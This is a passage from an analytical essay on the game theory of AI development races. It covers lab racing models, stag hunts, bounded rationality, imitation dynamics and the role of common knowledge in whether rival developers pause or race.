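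Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. If each firm thinks its rival is two-thirds likely to be rational, both stopping at once is an equilibrium when the news takes an average of 24 months to arrive, but not when it takes 17. With the shorter delay, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. With an average delay of 12 months, a firm gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium.

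These results also depend on development being the only source of danger. If existing systems stay dangerous after the firms stop development, a uniformly higher level of risk prolongs the race, because the firms have less future profit to protect.

### The size of the gap between three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the gap for an illustrative race between three labs. The race begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the payoffs of all three.

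| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the risk its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets every lab's share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Let *V* be the amount by which another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added up over the race). If a common rule delays all the labs together, they gain *V* and lose only *r*, the monthly discount rate, so they accept the delay if *V* ≥ *r*.

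A lab that delays alone reduces the industry's hazard by only *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of labs. It loses *r* and also some of its chance at the prize. If *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value and *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, this second loss is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. The lab therefore accepts the month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

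With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the right side is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality (the risk to other labs that each lab ignores) for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk is less clear-cut, because it depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first reduces the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first reduces the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The results differ because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.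 Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

The inputs are assumed, not measured. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chooses *κ* to produce that result. The contest's 7.5 points are therefore the remainder after accounting for the other two forces. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push the labs past the assumed speed.

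Gan defines the best outcome as the one with the highest joint payoff for the labs, leaving out benefits to customers and losses to everyone else. The public might therefore prefer a race even slower than 69 months, or a faster one if the technology would benefit people a great deal.

In Gan's model, partial measures reduce the risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three raise their safety spending from 5% of compute to 25%, they also put 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, doesn't slow the model's labs.

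Complete openness would be as effective as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the risk its research added. But labs publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### More firms, and races nobody wants to win

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Gan's results are similar, although each of Gan's labs keeps its own resources. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four.

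Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Something similar happens in the two-company matrix at a 20% risk, where racing is the better reply to a racing rival even though a certain win would be worth −10. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that this happens because a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they race.

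This suggests that governments should reduce the number of competitors, but not necessarily that they should restrict each one's resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it increases risk only when the number of firms is above the critical number. Below that number, it can make the race safer by leaving firms more to spend on precautions.

The evidence on leading by example is mixed. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps if it doesn't win. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

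### When racing could be best

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued for building AI quickly. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he held that companies should build AI aggressively without government interference, and that large firms should not be able to use false claims about risk to create a protected cartel. Fortune (2023) reports that he also wanted Western AI to achieve "absolute global dominance" over China, and wrote "We win, they lose."

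The argument from benefits holds only if the public gains a lot from AI and the risk is small. If the public gains 100 from a safe system and loses 900 in a catastrophe, a race produces a higher total for everyone than a pause does as long as the risk is below about 8.5%. At 5%, racing is both the only equilibrium and the outcome with the highest total, and an agreement between the companies to pause would resemble a harmful cartel. At 9%, racing is still the only equilibrium, but its total is negative. If the public could lose 3,000, a race would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 3%.

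Many Americans seem to doubt that faster AI development is in their interest. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But the poll didn't ask them to weigh particular benefits against a particular risk.

The argument from victory needs payoffs different from those in the matrix, where *W* cancels out of the total because one side's gain is the other's loss. A Western victory is therefore better for the world only if people outside the contest would also prefer that winner. The prospect of victory can still make racing the best choice for one side. At a 5% risk, a side with an 80% chance of winning expects a payoff of 1.2 if both race, more than the 0 from a mutual pause, while its rival expects −10.2. Two evenly matched sides would each expect −4.5 and prefer the pause.

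Even if a rival would never keep to a pause, as a supporter of racing might argue, it doesn't follow that a treaty both sides kept would be worse than a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, was predicting whether a treaty is possible when he called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

Nick Bostrom makes a more careful case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If the only alternative were never to build superintelligence, someone who expects to live 40 more years without it and 400 with it would maximise expected years of life by accepting any risk of catastrophe below 90%.

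The calculation is different for a delay. Suppose the same person has a 1% chance of dying each year, and waiting five years would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Waiting would be worthwhile because it would raise the person's chance of surviving to benefit from 80% to about 86%. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom himself recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly. His argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause. It also gives no weight to future generations, who would lose far more from human extinction than from AI arriving a few years late.

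### Why the forecast and the judgement are separate

Racing can be an equilibrium without being justified, because the test for an equilibrium leaves out the payoffs of people who aren't players and doesn't compare mutual racing with mutual pausing.

A company might defend racing by saying somebody else would build the system anyway. In the matrix, that is true only if the rival will race regardless. If the rival would have paused, the company creates the danger itself. In Gan's model, the defence is only partly true even when the other labs keep racing, because one lab can lower the risk from 75% to 57% by holding back.

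To predict a pause, an analyst has to identify something that would bring it about, such as a penalty or a government willing to act for the public, and not just show that a pause would be best.

A company can race and call for regulation without contradicting itself. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. But a company that wanted protection from new competitors could make the same appeal, so the appeal alone isn't enough to infer a company's payoffs.

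## What the forecast assumes about rational players

Every forecast so far treats a company or state as a rational player that chooses a best response. This assumes that the player has stable preferences, compares gambles by their expected payoffs, calculates correctly, knows its options and acts as one person. Each assumption can fail on its own, and the forecast of a race depends much more on some than on others.

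### Rational does not mean selfish or wise

A player is rational in this sense if its choices serve its goals, given its beliefs. The goals can be generous or vain, and the beliefs can be wrong. Duck of Minerva's *Rational Choice and Selfishness* (2013) points out that many rational-choice models purport to include altruism, though some critics say the theory rules it out.

The model with *p*, *W* and *D* describes the same game in smaller units when *W* = 1 and *D* = 9. At a 5% risk, a company that races alone gains 0.5 and leaves its rival with −1.4. If the company cares half as much about its rival's payoff as about its own, racing alone is worth 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so it would keep to a mutual pause but still race if its rival raced. If both companies care this much about each other's payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

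Other motives make a race more likely. If a government values the prestige of coming first as much as everything else it would get from a safe win, *W* rises to 2, and a mutual pause becomes stable only when the risk reaches about 18%, instead of 10%. Ethical motives can have the same effect, so racing doesn't show that a company is selfish. A company might believe that its own system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that its rival's has a 20% chance. If the rival is going to race anyway, joining with an even chance of winning cuts the risk to everyone from 20% to 12.5%.

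### Preferences, probabilities and options

Preferences change when a company replaces its chief executive or a government loses an election. This matters little if both sides choose once, because their preferences have to last only until they choose. It matters more for a pause that depends on a threat to retaliate years later, since whoever is in charge by then may not want to carry out the threat. An analyst can assign a probability to a change of leadership in the model. But as Duck of Minerva notes, a model that lets preferences vary doesn't explain why they vary.

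The assumption about expected payoffs is also doubtful, because people often don't weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. A board that treated a 5% risk of catastrophe as if it were 12% would expect to lose 0.2 by racing alone, instead of gaining 0.5, and would keep a mutual pause. The assumption hardly matters if the rival is already racing, because the risk of catastrophe is then the same whether or not the company races, so any company that would rather win than lose will race.

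Some race models also require players to make difficult calculations. In the patent race of Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, the firm that starts late drops out immediately because it works out how the whole race would go. The matrix requires much less calculation. At a 5% risk, a company that estimates the gain from racing alone at 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5 still races. Small errors matter mainly near a 10% risk, where that gain is close to zero.

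Players may not know all their options, either. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy at first wanted a small "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missiles, according to Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). The Air Force told him that it might not destroy them all. It had classed the missiles as mobile and planned only a much larger attack. In the second week, civilian experts found that the missiles took six days to move and reassemble, which made the small strike a real option, but by then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade.

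An analyst can limit the model to the options the players see, but outsiders rarely know what those are. If a company's staff give the board two plans, one to launch this month and one to launch next month, a model in which the board chooses between racing and pausing describes a decision the board never made.

### A company or state as one person

Allison mainly criticised the habit of explaining a government's actions as the choice of one person with "a single utility function". He proposed two alternatives, which treat those actions as the output of large organisations following their usual routines or as the result of bargaining among officials with different aims. He compared foreign policy to a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves. The observer would assume that a single player was trying to win, but several people might share control of the pieces and want different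 things.

The blockade itself may be an example. Kennedy agreed to stop Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to decide. According to published accounts, the Navy moved its line as ordered. Allison inferred from where the Navy first boarded a ship that it had kept to its original line, up to 500 miles out, though he admitted that this was somewhat speculative. If he was right, anyone who treated the position of the line as a message from Kennedy would have misread it. A company could similarly seem to break a pause because one of its teams had kept working.

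An AI company has investors, directors and employees, who may want different things. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% and the rival pauses. Directors who count a catastrophe as a loss of 9 expect −0.5 from racing. Investors who count only their own stake, worth 1, expect 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. To give the company a single payoff, an analyst must decide how much weight each group has. With equal weights, racing is worth 0.1, so the company races. If the directors have 60% of the weight, racing is worth −0.02, so the company pauses. Investors can change these weights by withholding money, and employees can change them by threatening to leave or by publishing open letters.

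Sometimes no set of weights will do. Imagine that three ministries vote on whether their country should race, slow down or pause.

| Ministry | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Race | Slow down | Pause |
| Economy | Slow down | Pause | Race |
| Science | Pause | Race | Slow down |

Two of the three ministries prefer racing to slowing down, two prefer slowing down to pausing, and two prefer pausing to racing. Each ministry ranks the options consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no payoffs can represent what the government as a whole wants. The government's choice may depend on which pair of options comes to a vote first.

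Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that Allison made his rational actor too simple. Allison's actor seems to have one goal at a time, looks at a single period and faces no uncertainty about its rivals. A rational actor can have several goals, with a utility function that settles the trade-offs between them. They also complain that *Essence of Decision* never mentions Nash equilibrium, although the result of the Cuban missile crisis depended on what both governments did.

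Apparent confusion inside a government can also come from strategy. In one of Bendor and Hammond's examples, each government acts as a single person. The United States chooses how closely to inspect Cuba while the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. As in the inspection game between a firm and its rival, the only equilibrium is mixed, so both governments are unpredictable. With the example's payoffs, the Soviet Union installs missiles three times in five and the United States inspects closely one time in three.

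This is a good defence of rational-actor models in general, but it doesn't solve the problem of the three ministries. A utility function can settle a conflict between one person's goals, but several people need a procedure for reaching a decision, and the result can depend on the procedure. An analyst could treat the ministries as players in a game of their own, but would need to know much more about them. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* also criticises Allison's account, arguing that even the revised edition of 1999 doesn't explain the crisis.

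Treating a company as one person is safest when the people who could control it would all make the same choice. At a 5% risk, both the directors and the investors in the example gain by racing, so it doesn't matter which group is in charge. Between 10% and 50%, they disagree about whether to break a mutual pause, but both would choose to race if the rival were already racing.

### When any behaviour can count as rational

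Payoffs can include any motive, so an analyst can always find one that fits what happened. Under what Allison called the "rationality theorem", as reported in Wikipedia's *Rationality theorem*, an imaginative analyst can write many objective functions that a given pattern of activity maximises, whatever the pattern.

For example, the matrix predicts a race at a 5% risk. If both companies pause instead, the analyst can say that each would have felt guilt worth 0.6 if it had raced, which turns the gain of 0.5 from racing alone into a loss of 0.1. If they had raced, the analyst would have left out the guilt. No behaviour could then contradict the theory, so it would predict nothing.

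An analyst can avoid this by fixing the payoffs first and then using them for more than one prediction. If guilt lowers the payoff from racing by 0.6, each company should break the pause if the risk falls to 3%, because racing alone would then gain it 0.7 before guilt. It should also race if its rival does, because before guilt, racing would then be 0.95 better than pausing. If the companies kept pausing in both cases, the explanation would be wrong. The analyst can also look for independent evidence of a motive, such as money a company has given up for safety in earlier decisions.

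### Players who make mistakes

An analyst can allow for errors instead of adding motives. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced an equilibrium for players who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, and who make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Each player knows that the others err and takes this into account.

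In the most common version, called logit, a company races with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*λg*)),

where *g* is the expected gain from racing instead of pausing, exp(*x*) is the constant 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and *λ* is the player's precision. If *λ* is zero, the company chooses at random. As *λ* grows, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

At a 5% risk, a company gains 0.5 by racing if its rival pauses and 0.95 if its rival races. If the rival races with probability *r*, the company's expected gain from racing is *g* = 0.5 + 0.45*r*. In equilibrium, the company also races with probability *r*. With *λ* = 1, *r* is about 69%, because *g* is then 0.81 and the formula gives 69% again. Both companies therefore race only 48% of the time, even though racing is dominant.

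Another model, level-k reasoning, limits how far players think ahead. A level-0 player chooses without thinking, usually at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. At a 15% risk, a level-1 player facing a level-0 player who flips a coin gains 0.85 − 0.675 = 0.175 by racing, so it races. At a 30% risk it would lose 0.65, so it pauses. Players at higher levels make the same choice at each risk.

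The table shows what each model predicts. The middle columns use logit with a precision of 1.

| Risk of catastrophe | Each company races | Both race | At least one races | Level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 48% | 91% | Race |
| 15% | 57% | 32% | 81% | Race |
| 20% | 45% | 21% | 70% | Pause |
| 30% | 18% | 3% | 33% | Pause |

When racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, errors make it much less common for both companies to race. But at least one still races 91% of the time, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls only from 5% to 4.5%. When the risk is 30%, two perfectly rational companies that trusted each other would both pause and face no danger, but errors raise the chance of catastrophe to about 10%.

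Both models also select the risk-dominant equilibrium in this matrix. Level-1 players switch from racing to pausing at a risk of about 18%, which is also where pausing becomes risk-dominant, because both calculations assume a rival equally likely to race or pause. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in nearly all games, logit picks out one Nash equilibrium as errors shrink to zero. Here, gradually raising *λ* from zero leads to the risk-dominant one.

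The level-k forecast depends heavily on what level-0 players do. Higher-level players race even at a 30% risk if everyone expects the unthinking level-0 company to keep racing because it already is, but they pause even at 15% if everyone expects that company to pause. In the inspection game between a firm and its rival, the players' choices never settle as the level rises. If level-0 players flip a coin, the firm complies at levels 1 and 2, cheats at levels 3 and 4, and complies again at level 5.

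Precision is just as hard to know in advance. Its value depends on the units of the payoffs, so *λ* = 1 here is equivalent to *λ* = 0.1 with *W* = 10 and *D* = 90. According to *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007), the "errors" can also represent motives that the analyst left out, not only mistakes.

This brings back the problem of flexibility. Haile and colleagues proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any one game of this kind, unless the analyst restricts the errors enough. The logit version restricts them more, but they warn that it may rule out little in a symmetric game with two choices. At a 5% risk, for example, each frequency of racing from 50% to almost 100% matches some value of *λ*.

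A book chapter, *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, gives a more favourable result. It shows that even without a specific formula such as logit, the model strongly restricts which data are consistent with it if the players' responses satisfy four intuitive axioms. In either case, an analyst learns more by estimating *λ* at one level of risk and using it to predict behaviour at another, as the table does, than by fitting each case separately. Experimenters have tested both models in this and other ways, mostly with students playing for small sums.

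### Equilibrium without reasoning

Players can also reach an equilibrium by copying whoever does well, as in Nash's mass-action interpretation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to AI. In its model, pairs of developers race through a fixed number of steps. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Each step brings some income, which an unsafe developer loses if it is caught. The first to finish wins a large prize, which developers share if they finish together.

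In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. The payoffs are averages per step, so finishing sooner is itself a benefit. If *v* is 1.5, the risk of disaster is 60% and the prize is worth 1 per step at normal speed, a developer's payoffs are roughly as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

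This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the developers in the model don't work that out. In a population of 100, they compare their average payoffs and sometimes copy each other's strategies. The probability of copying follows the same curve as the logit formula, with the difference in payoffs in place of *g*. Occasionally, a developer tries another strategy at random. The forecast is the share of time the population spends on each strategy.

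Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the risk is above 1 − 1/*v*, or 33% in this example, but imitation favours safety only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these figures the dilemma zone and argue that a short race needs regulation only in that range. Under the payoffs in the table, the game is a deadlock below 33% risk, a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67%, and a stag hunt in which unsafe development is still risk-dominant from 67% to 78%. The dilemma zone grows with more than two developers, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

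Some developers in the model start safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy doesn't help in a short race, because a developer that falls one step behind has already lost the prize. In a long race, of up to a million steps, the regular income matters more than the prize, and safe and reciprocating developers usually take over. Han and colleagues also find that in some cases with fairly low risk, the population becomes too cautious, and they suggest that regulators should then encourage risk-taking.

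That advice depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the model, an unsafe developer loses its gains if a disaster occurs, and in an extension the disaster also harms the other participants, but nobody outside the race loses anything. The case for encouraging risk would be much weaker if a disaster could also harm the public.

The outcome also depends on who copies whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the developers in networks. The results barely changed when each developer could interact only with its neighbours on a grid, but unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few. This suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies.

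In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that Han and colleagues' model leaves out strategic choice and assumes that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. They argue that deploying a new technology always carries some risk and that a failure also affects the other players. The objection about harm to other players is only partly fair, because Han and colleagues report that their main conclusions for short races hold when the participants share the damage.

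The first point is more serious. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader may try to pay a laggard to stay out of the race. The laggard refuses because it foresees that the leader will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. It may accept a share of the leader's technology instead, since this keeps it close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. Developers who only copy past successes would have no reason to refuse the payments or to seek shared technology instead.

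### Learning from a race that happens once

Imitation also takes time, and a decisive race may happen only once. In the model of Han and colleagues, developers can suffer a disaster and then copy someone more successful, but a catastrophe on the scale of *D* might leave nobody to learn from it.

A few safe races could mislead an imitator. At a 20% risk, a company that races alone has an expected payoff of −1. But three such races in a row have about a 51% chance of all ending safely, and an imitator who watched them would see the racer gain 1 each time and conclude that racing is worthwhile.

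Developers get practice from smaller contests, such as the race to release each new model. They can learn how quickly their rivals respond and whether customers punish careless releases. These lessons apply to a decisive race only if the payoffs are similar. A company that has learned to skip tests because past failures did little harm could keep the habit when a failure would be catastrophic.

Selection can happen before any decisive race. If investors give more money to the fastest developers and cautious ones fall behind, most companies still at the frontier when the decisive race begins may be ones that race out of habit. They could then race at a 30% risk even against a rival willing to pause, although pausing would be the best response. If customers and regulators instead punished companies that skipped precautions, the survivors might be the cautious ones.

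## What the forecast assumes players know about each other

Rational companies with the same payoffs can behave differently depending on what they know about each other. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and *D* = 9*W*, two companies that both accept the 20% figure might pause. But if one suspects the other thinks the risk is negligible, it may race, no matter how worried the other really is.

### Common and mutual knowledge

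A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. Suppose a government laboratory sends each company a confidential report that puts the risk at 20%. Both companies then know the figure, but neither knows whether the other does. If the laboratory's director reads the report aloud at a meeting with both chief executives, the figure becomes common knowledge, because each sees the other hear it and knows that the other sees this too.

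The philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, and the mathematician Robert Aumann gave it a formal definition in 1976. Aumann's definition starts from a list of possible states of the world. Each player's information sorts these states into groups whose members the player can't tell apart. A player knows a fact if it is true in every state of the group that contains the actual state.

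To test whether a fact is common knowledge between companies A and B, we start with the actual state and add every state that A can't tell apart from it. We then add every state that B can't tell apart from any of those, and keep alternating between A and B until there is nothing left to add. The fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every state on the final list, including those reached only through a long chain.

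### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) uses such a chain to show how much the last doubt can matter. Two players face one of two coordination problems, and only one player learns which. The same idea applies to the race matrix.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 16%, and only company A finds out which. If it is 16%, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's computer. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each company then sees how many messages its own computer sent.

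| Messages sent in total | Risk | Totals A considers possible | Totals B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 16% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 16% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

If the total is 2, both companies know the risk is 16%, but A doesn't know that B knows, because A can't rule out a total of 1. If the total is 3, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that A knows this. Each further message adds a layer of knowledge. However long the exchange lasts, the chain still leads back to a total of 0, where the risk is 5%, so the 16% risk never becomes common knowledge.

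At a 5% risk, racing is dominant, so A races if its computer sent nothing. If B's computer sent nothing, B concludes that the risk is almost certainly 5% and that A is racing, so B races too. If A's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message or B's reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because B's computer replies only if the message arrives. A therefore thinks it at least 50% likely that B received nothing and is racing. At a 16% risk, a company pauses only if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to pause, so A races. B can work this out, so B races if its computer sent only one message, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

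On average, the computers send about 100 messages before one gets lost. Even then, both companies race, although they could have paused if the risk had been common knowledge. Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical because players with very many layers of "A knows that B knows" are still in a quite different position from players with common knowledge.

The result depends on the risk, however. If the two possible risks are 5% and 20%, a company needs to be only 44% sure that its rival will pause. When A's computer has sent one message, A can put the chance that B received it and will pause at 49.7%, which is enough. Pausing can then be an equilibrium for companies that have sent at least one message, even if up to one message in five is lost. A small failure of common knowledge therefore ruins a pause only where racing is risk-dominant, which is where the pause was already fragile.

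Abraham and colleagues suggest that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks. A joint announcement could provide that knowledge more effectively than private assurances, but it would help only if the risk were high enough, since learning together that the risk is 5% would just confirm to both sides that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

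### What an equilibrium requires

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that common knowledge plays a much smaller part in Nash equilibrium than many economists used to claim. Many had written that the equilibrium depends on common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality or of their strategies. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen such statements, including their own. In 1987, Aumann wrote that the assumption of common knowledge "underlies all of game theory".

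In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knows its own payoffs and chooses rationally will race even if it is completely wrong about its rival's payoffs.

The forecast requires slightly more knowledge if only one company has a dominant strategy. For example, suppose A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 5%, so that B races whatever A does. A races too if it knows B's payoffs and that B is rational, but neither company has to know anything about what the other knows.

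In a stag hunt, common knowledge of rationality and of the payoffs does not guarantee an equilibrium. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out in 1984 what such knowledge implies. They called a strategy rationalizable if a player could defend it by a belief about the others' strategies, which the others could defend in the same way, and so on. At a 20% risk, A can defend pausing if it believes that B will pause because B expects A to pause. B can defend racing if it believes that A will race because A expects B to race. Both beliefs are consistent with common knowledge of rationality. A may therefore pause while B races, which is not an equilibrium, and each will have guessed wrong about the other without making an error in reasoning.

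Aumann and Brandenburger give conditions that would rule out such wrong guesses. If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition of Nash equilibrium, because a rational player chooses a best response to what it knows the others are choosing. The players don't need to know that the others are rational.

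Their main results cover players who are unsure what the others will do. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' choices a "conjecture" and, like Harsanyi, treat a mixed strategy as a description of those probabilities. With two players, if both know the payoffs and that both are rational, and each knows the other's conjecture, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. These facts need only be mutual knowledge.

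For example, suppose that at a 20% risk, A thinks B is 80% likely to pause, and B knows this. Since 80% is above the 44% needed for A to pause, B can infer that A will certainly pause. B's best response is then to pause too. A knows what B believes and that B is rational, so A should be certain that B will pause, which contradicts the original 80%. If both companies know each other's conjectures, the only probabilities of pausing consistent with this reasoning are 0%, 44% and 100%, which correspond to the game's three equilibria.

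### More than two players

The forecast requires stronger conditions when three or more companies are racing. A and B may have different conjectures about C, and then no single probability describes what they expect C to do. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore assume mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, common knowledge of the conjectures, and a common prior. A common prior means the players would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information.

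The forecast can fail even when companies agree about how likely each rival is to make each choice, because they may disagree about whether the rivals' choices are linked. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. In equilibrium each chooses heads half the time. A third player can take a safe payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. The third player agrees that each of the others is equally likely to choose heads or tails, but thinks their choices are linked, so that the coins match 75% of the time. The bet then pays 2.25 on average, so the third player takes it. In the game's only Nash equilibrium the choices are independent, so the bet pays 1.5 on average and the third player should refuse it. An AI company might likewise agree with everyone else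 about how likely each of its two rivals is to pause, yet expect both to make the same choice.

The assumption that AI developers share a prior is also hard to accept. Aumann proved in 1976 that if people share a prior and their estimates of a probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. AI developers and researchers openly disagree about the risk of catastrophe, even after hearing one another's estimates. Either they don't share a prior about the risk or they don't take the stated estimates at face value. Both possibilities make it harder to assume that they share a prior about what their competitors will do.

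These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players who know very little can still, in Aumann and Brandenburger's words, "blunder into a Nash equilibrium". When the conditions hold, an analyst has reason to expect an equilibrium without relying on luck.

The most demanding assumption is that each developer knows what its rival will do, or what it believes. Aumann and Brandenburger call knowledge of others' choices "undoubtedly a strong assumption" and offer a modest defence of assuming that players know each other's beliefs. For example, a car buyer may know which statistics a salesman has about how customers bargain, and so what he expects of her. Nobody has such statistics about companies close to building superintelligence. A developer might learn a rival's beliefs from leaks, former employees or public statements, but a rival that expects this has a reason to mislead it.

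### Rivals of unknown type

In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games of incomplete information, in which players don't know each other's payoffs. He gave each player several possible "types". A player knows its own type but knows only the probabilities of the other players' types. The analyst then looks for a set of plans, one for each type, in which no type can gain by changing its own plan.

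Suppose a share *t* of possible rivals think the risk of catastrophe is negligible and always race, while the rest are worried, put the risk at 20%, and plan to pause. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, a worried company that pauses gets 0 against a worried rival and −26 against an unworried one, for an average of −26*t*. If it races, it gets −10 and −18 respectively, for an average of −10 − 8*t*. Pausing is at least as good as racing if 18*t* is no more than 10, so *t* can be at most about 56%. This is equivalent to the earlier trust condition, because the share of worried rivals, 1 − *t*, must be at least *q*\*, or 44%.

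The limit is 19% if worried companies put the risk at 12%, and 74% if they put it at 30%. A company whose risk estimate is only slightly above the threshold for a stag hunt can therefore tolerate very few reckless rivals.

The forecast also becomes less definite. If *t* is 30% and worried companies put the risk at 20%, worried companies pause in one equilibrium. Two companies drawn at random then both pause 49% of the time, exactly one races 42% of the time, and both race 9% of the time. In another equilibrium, every type races. An observer who sees one company racing can't tell whether it is unworried or just doesn't trust its rival to pause.

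Evidence about a rival's type can change the outcome. Suppose a worried company thinks its rival is 60% likely to be unworried, so it plans to race. It then sees the rival delay a profitable product for safety tests. If worried companies would do this 80% of the time and unworried ones 20%, the chance that the rival is unworried falls to 27%, and the company can pause. But an unworried company wants its rival to pause, so it might stage the same delay if it lost little profit by doing so. A delay that both types would choose isn't evidence of either, so the most persuasive evidence is a sacrifice that only a worried company would find worthwhile.

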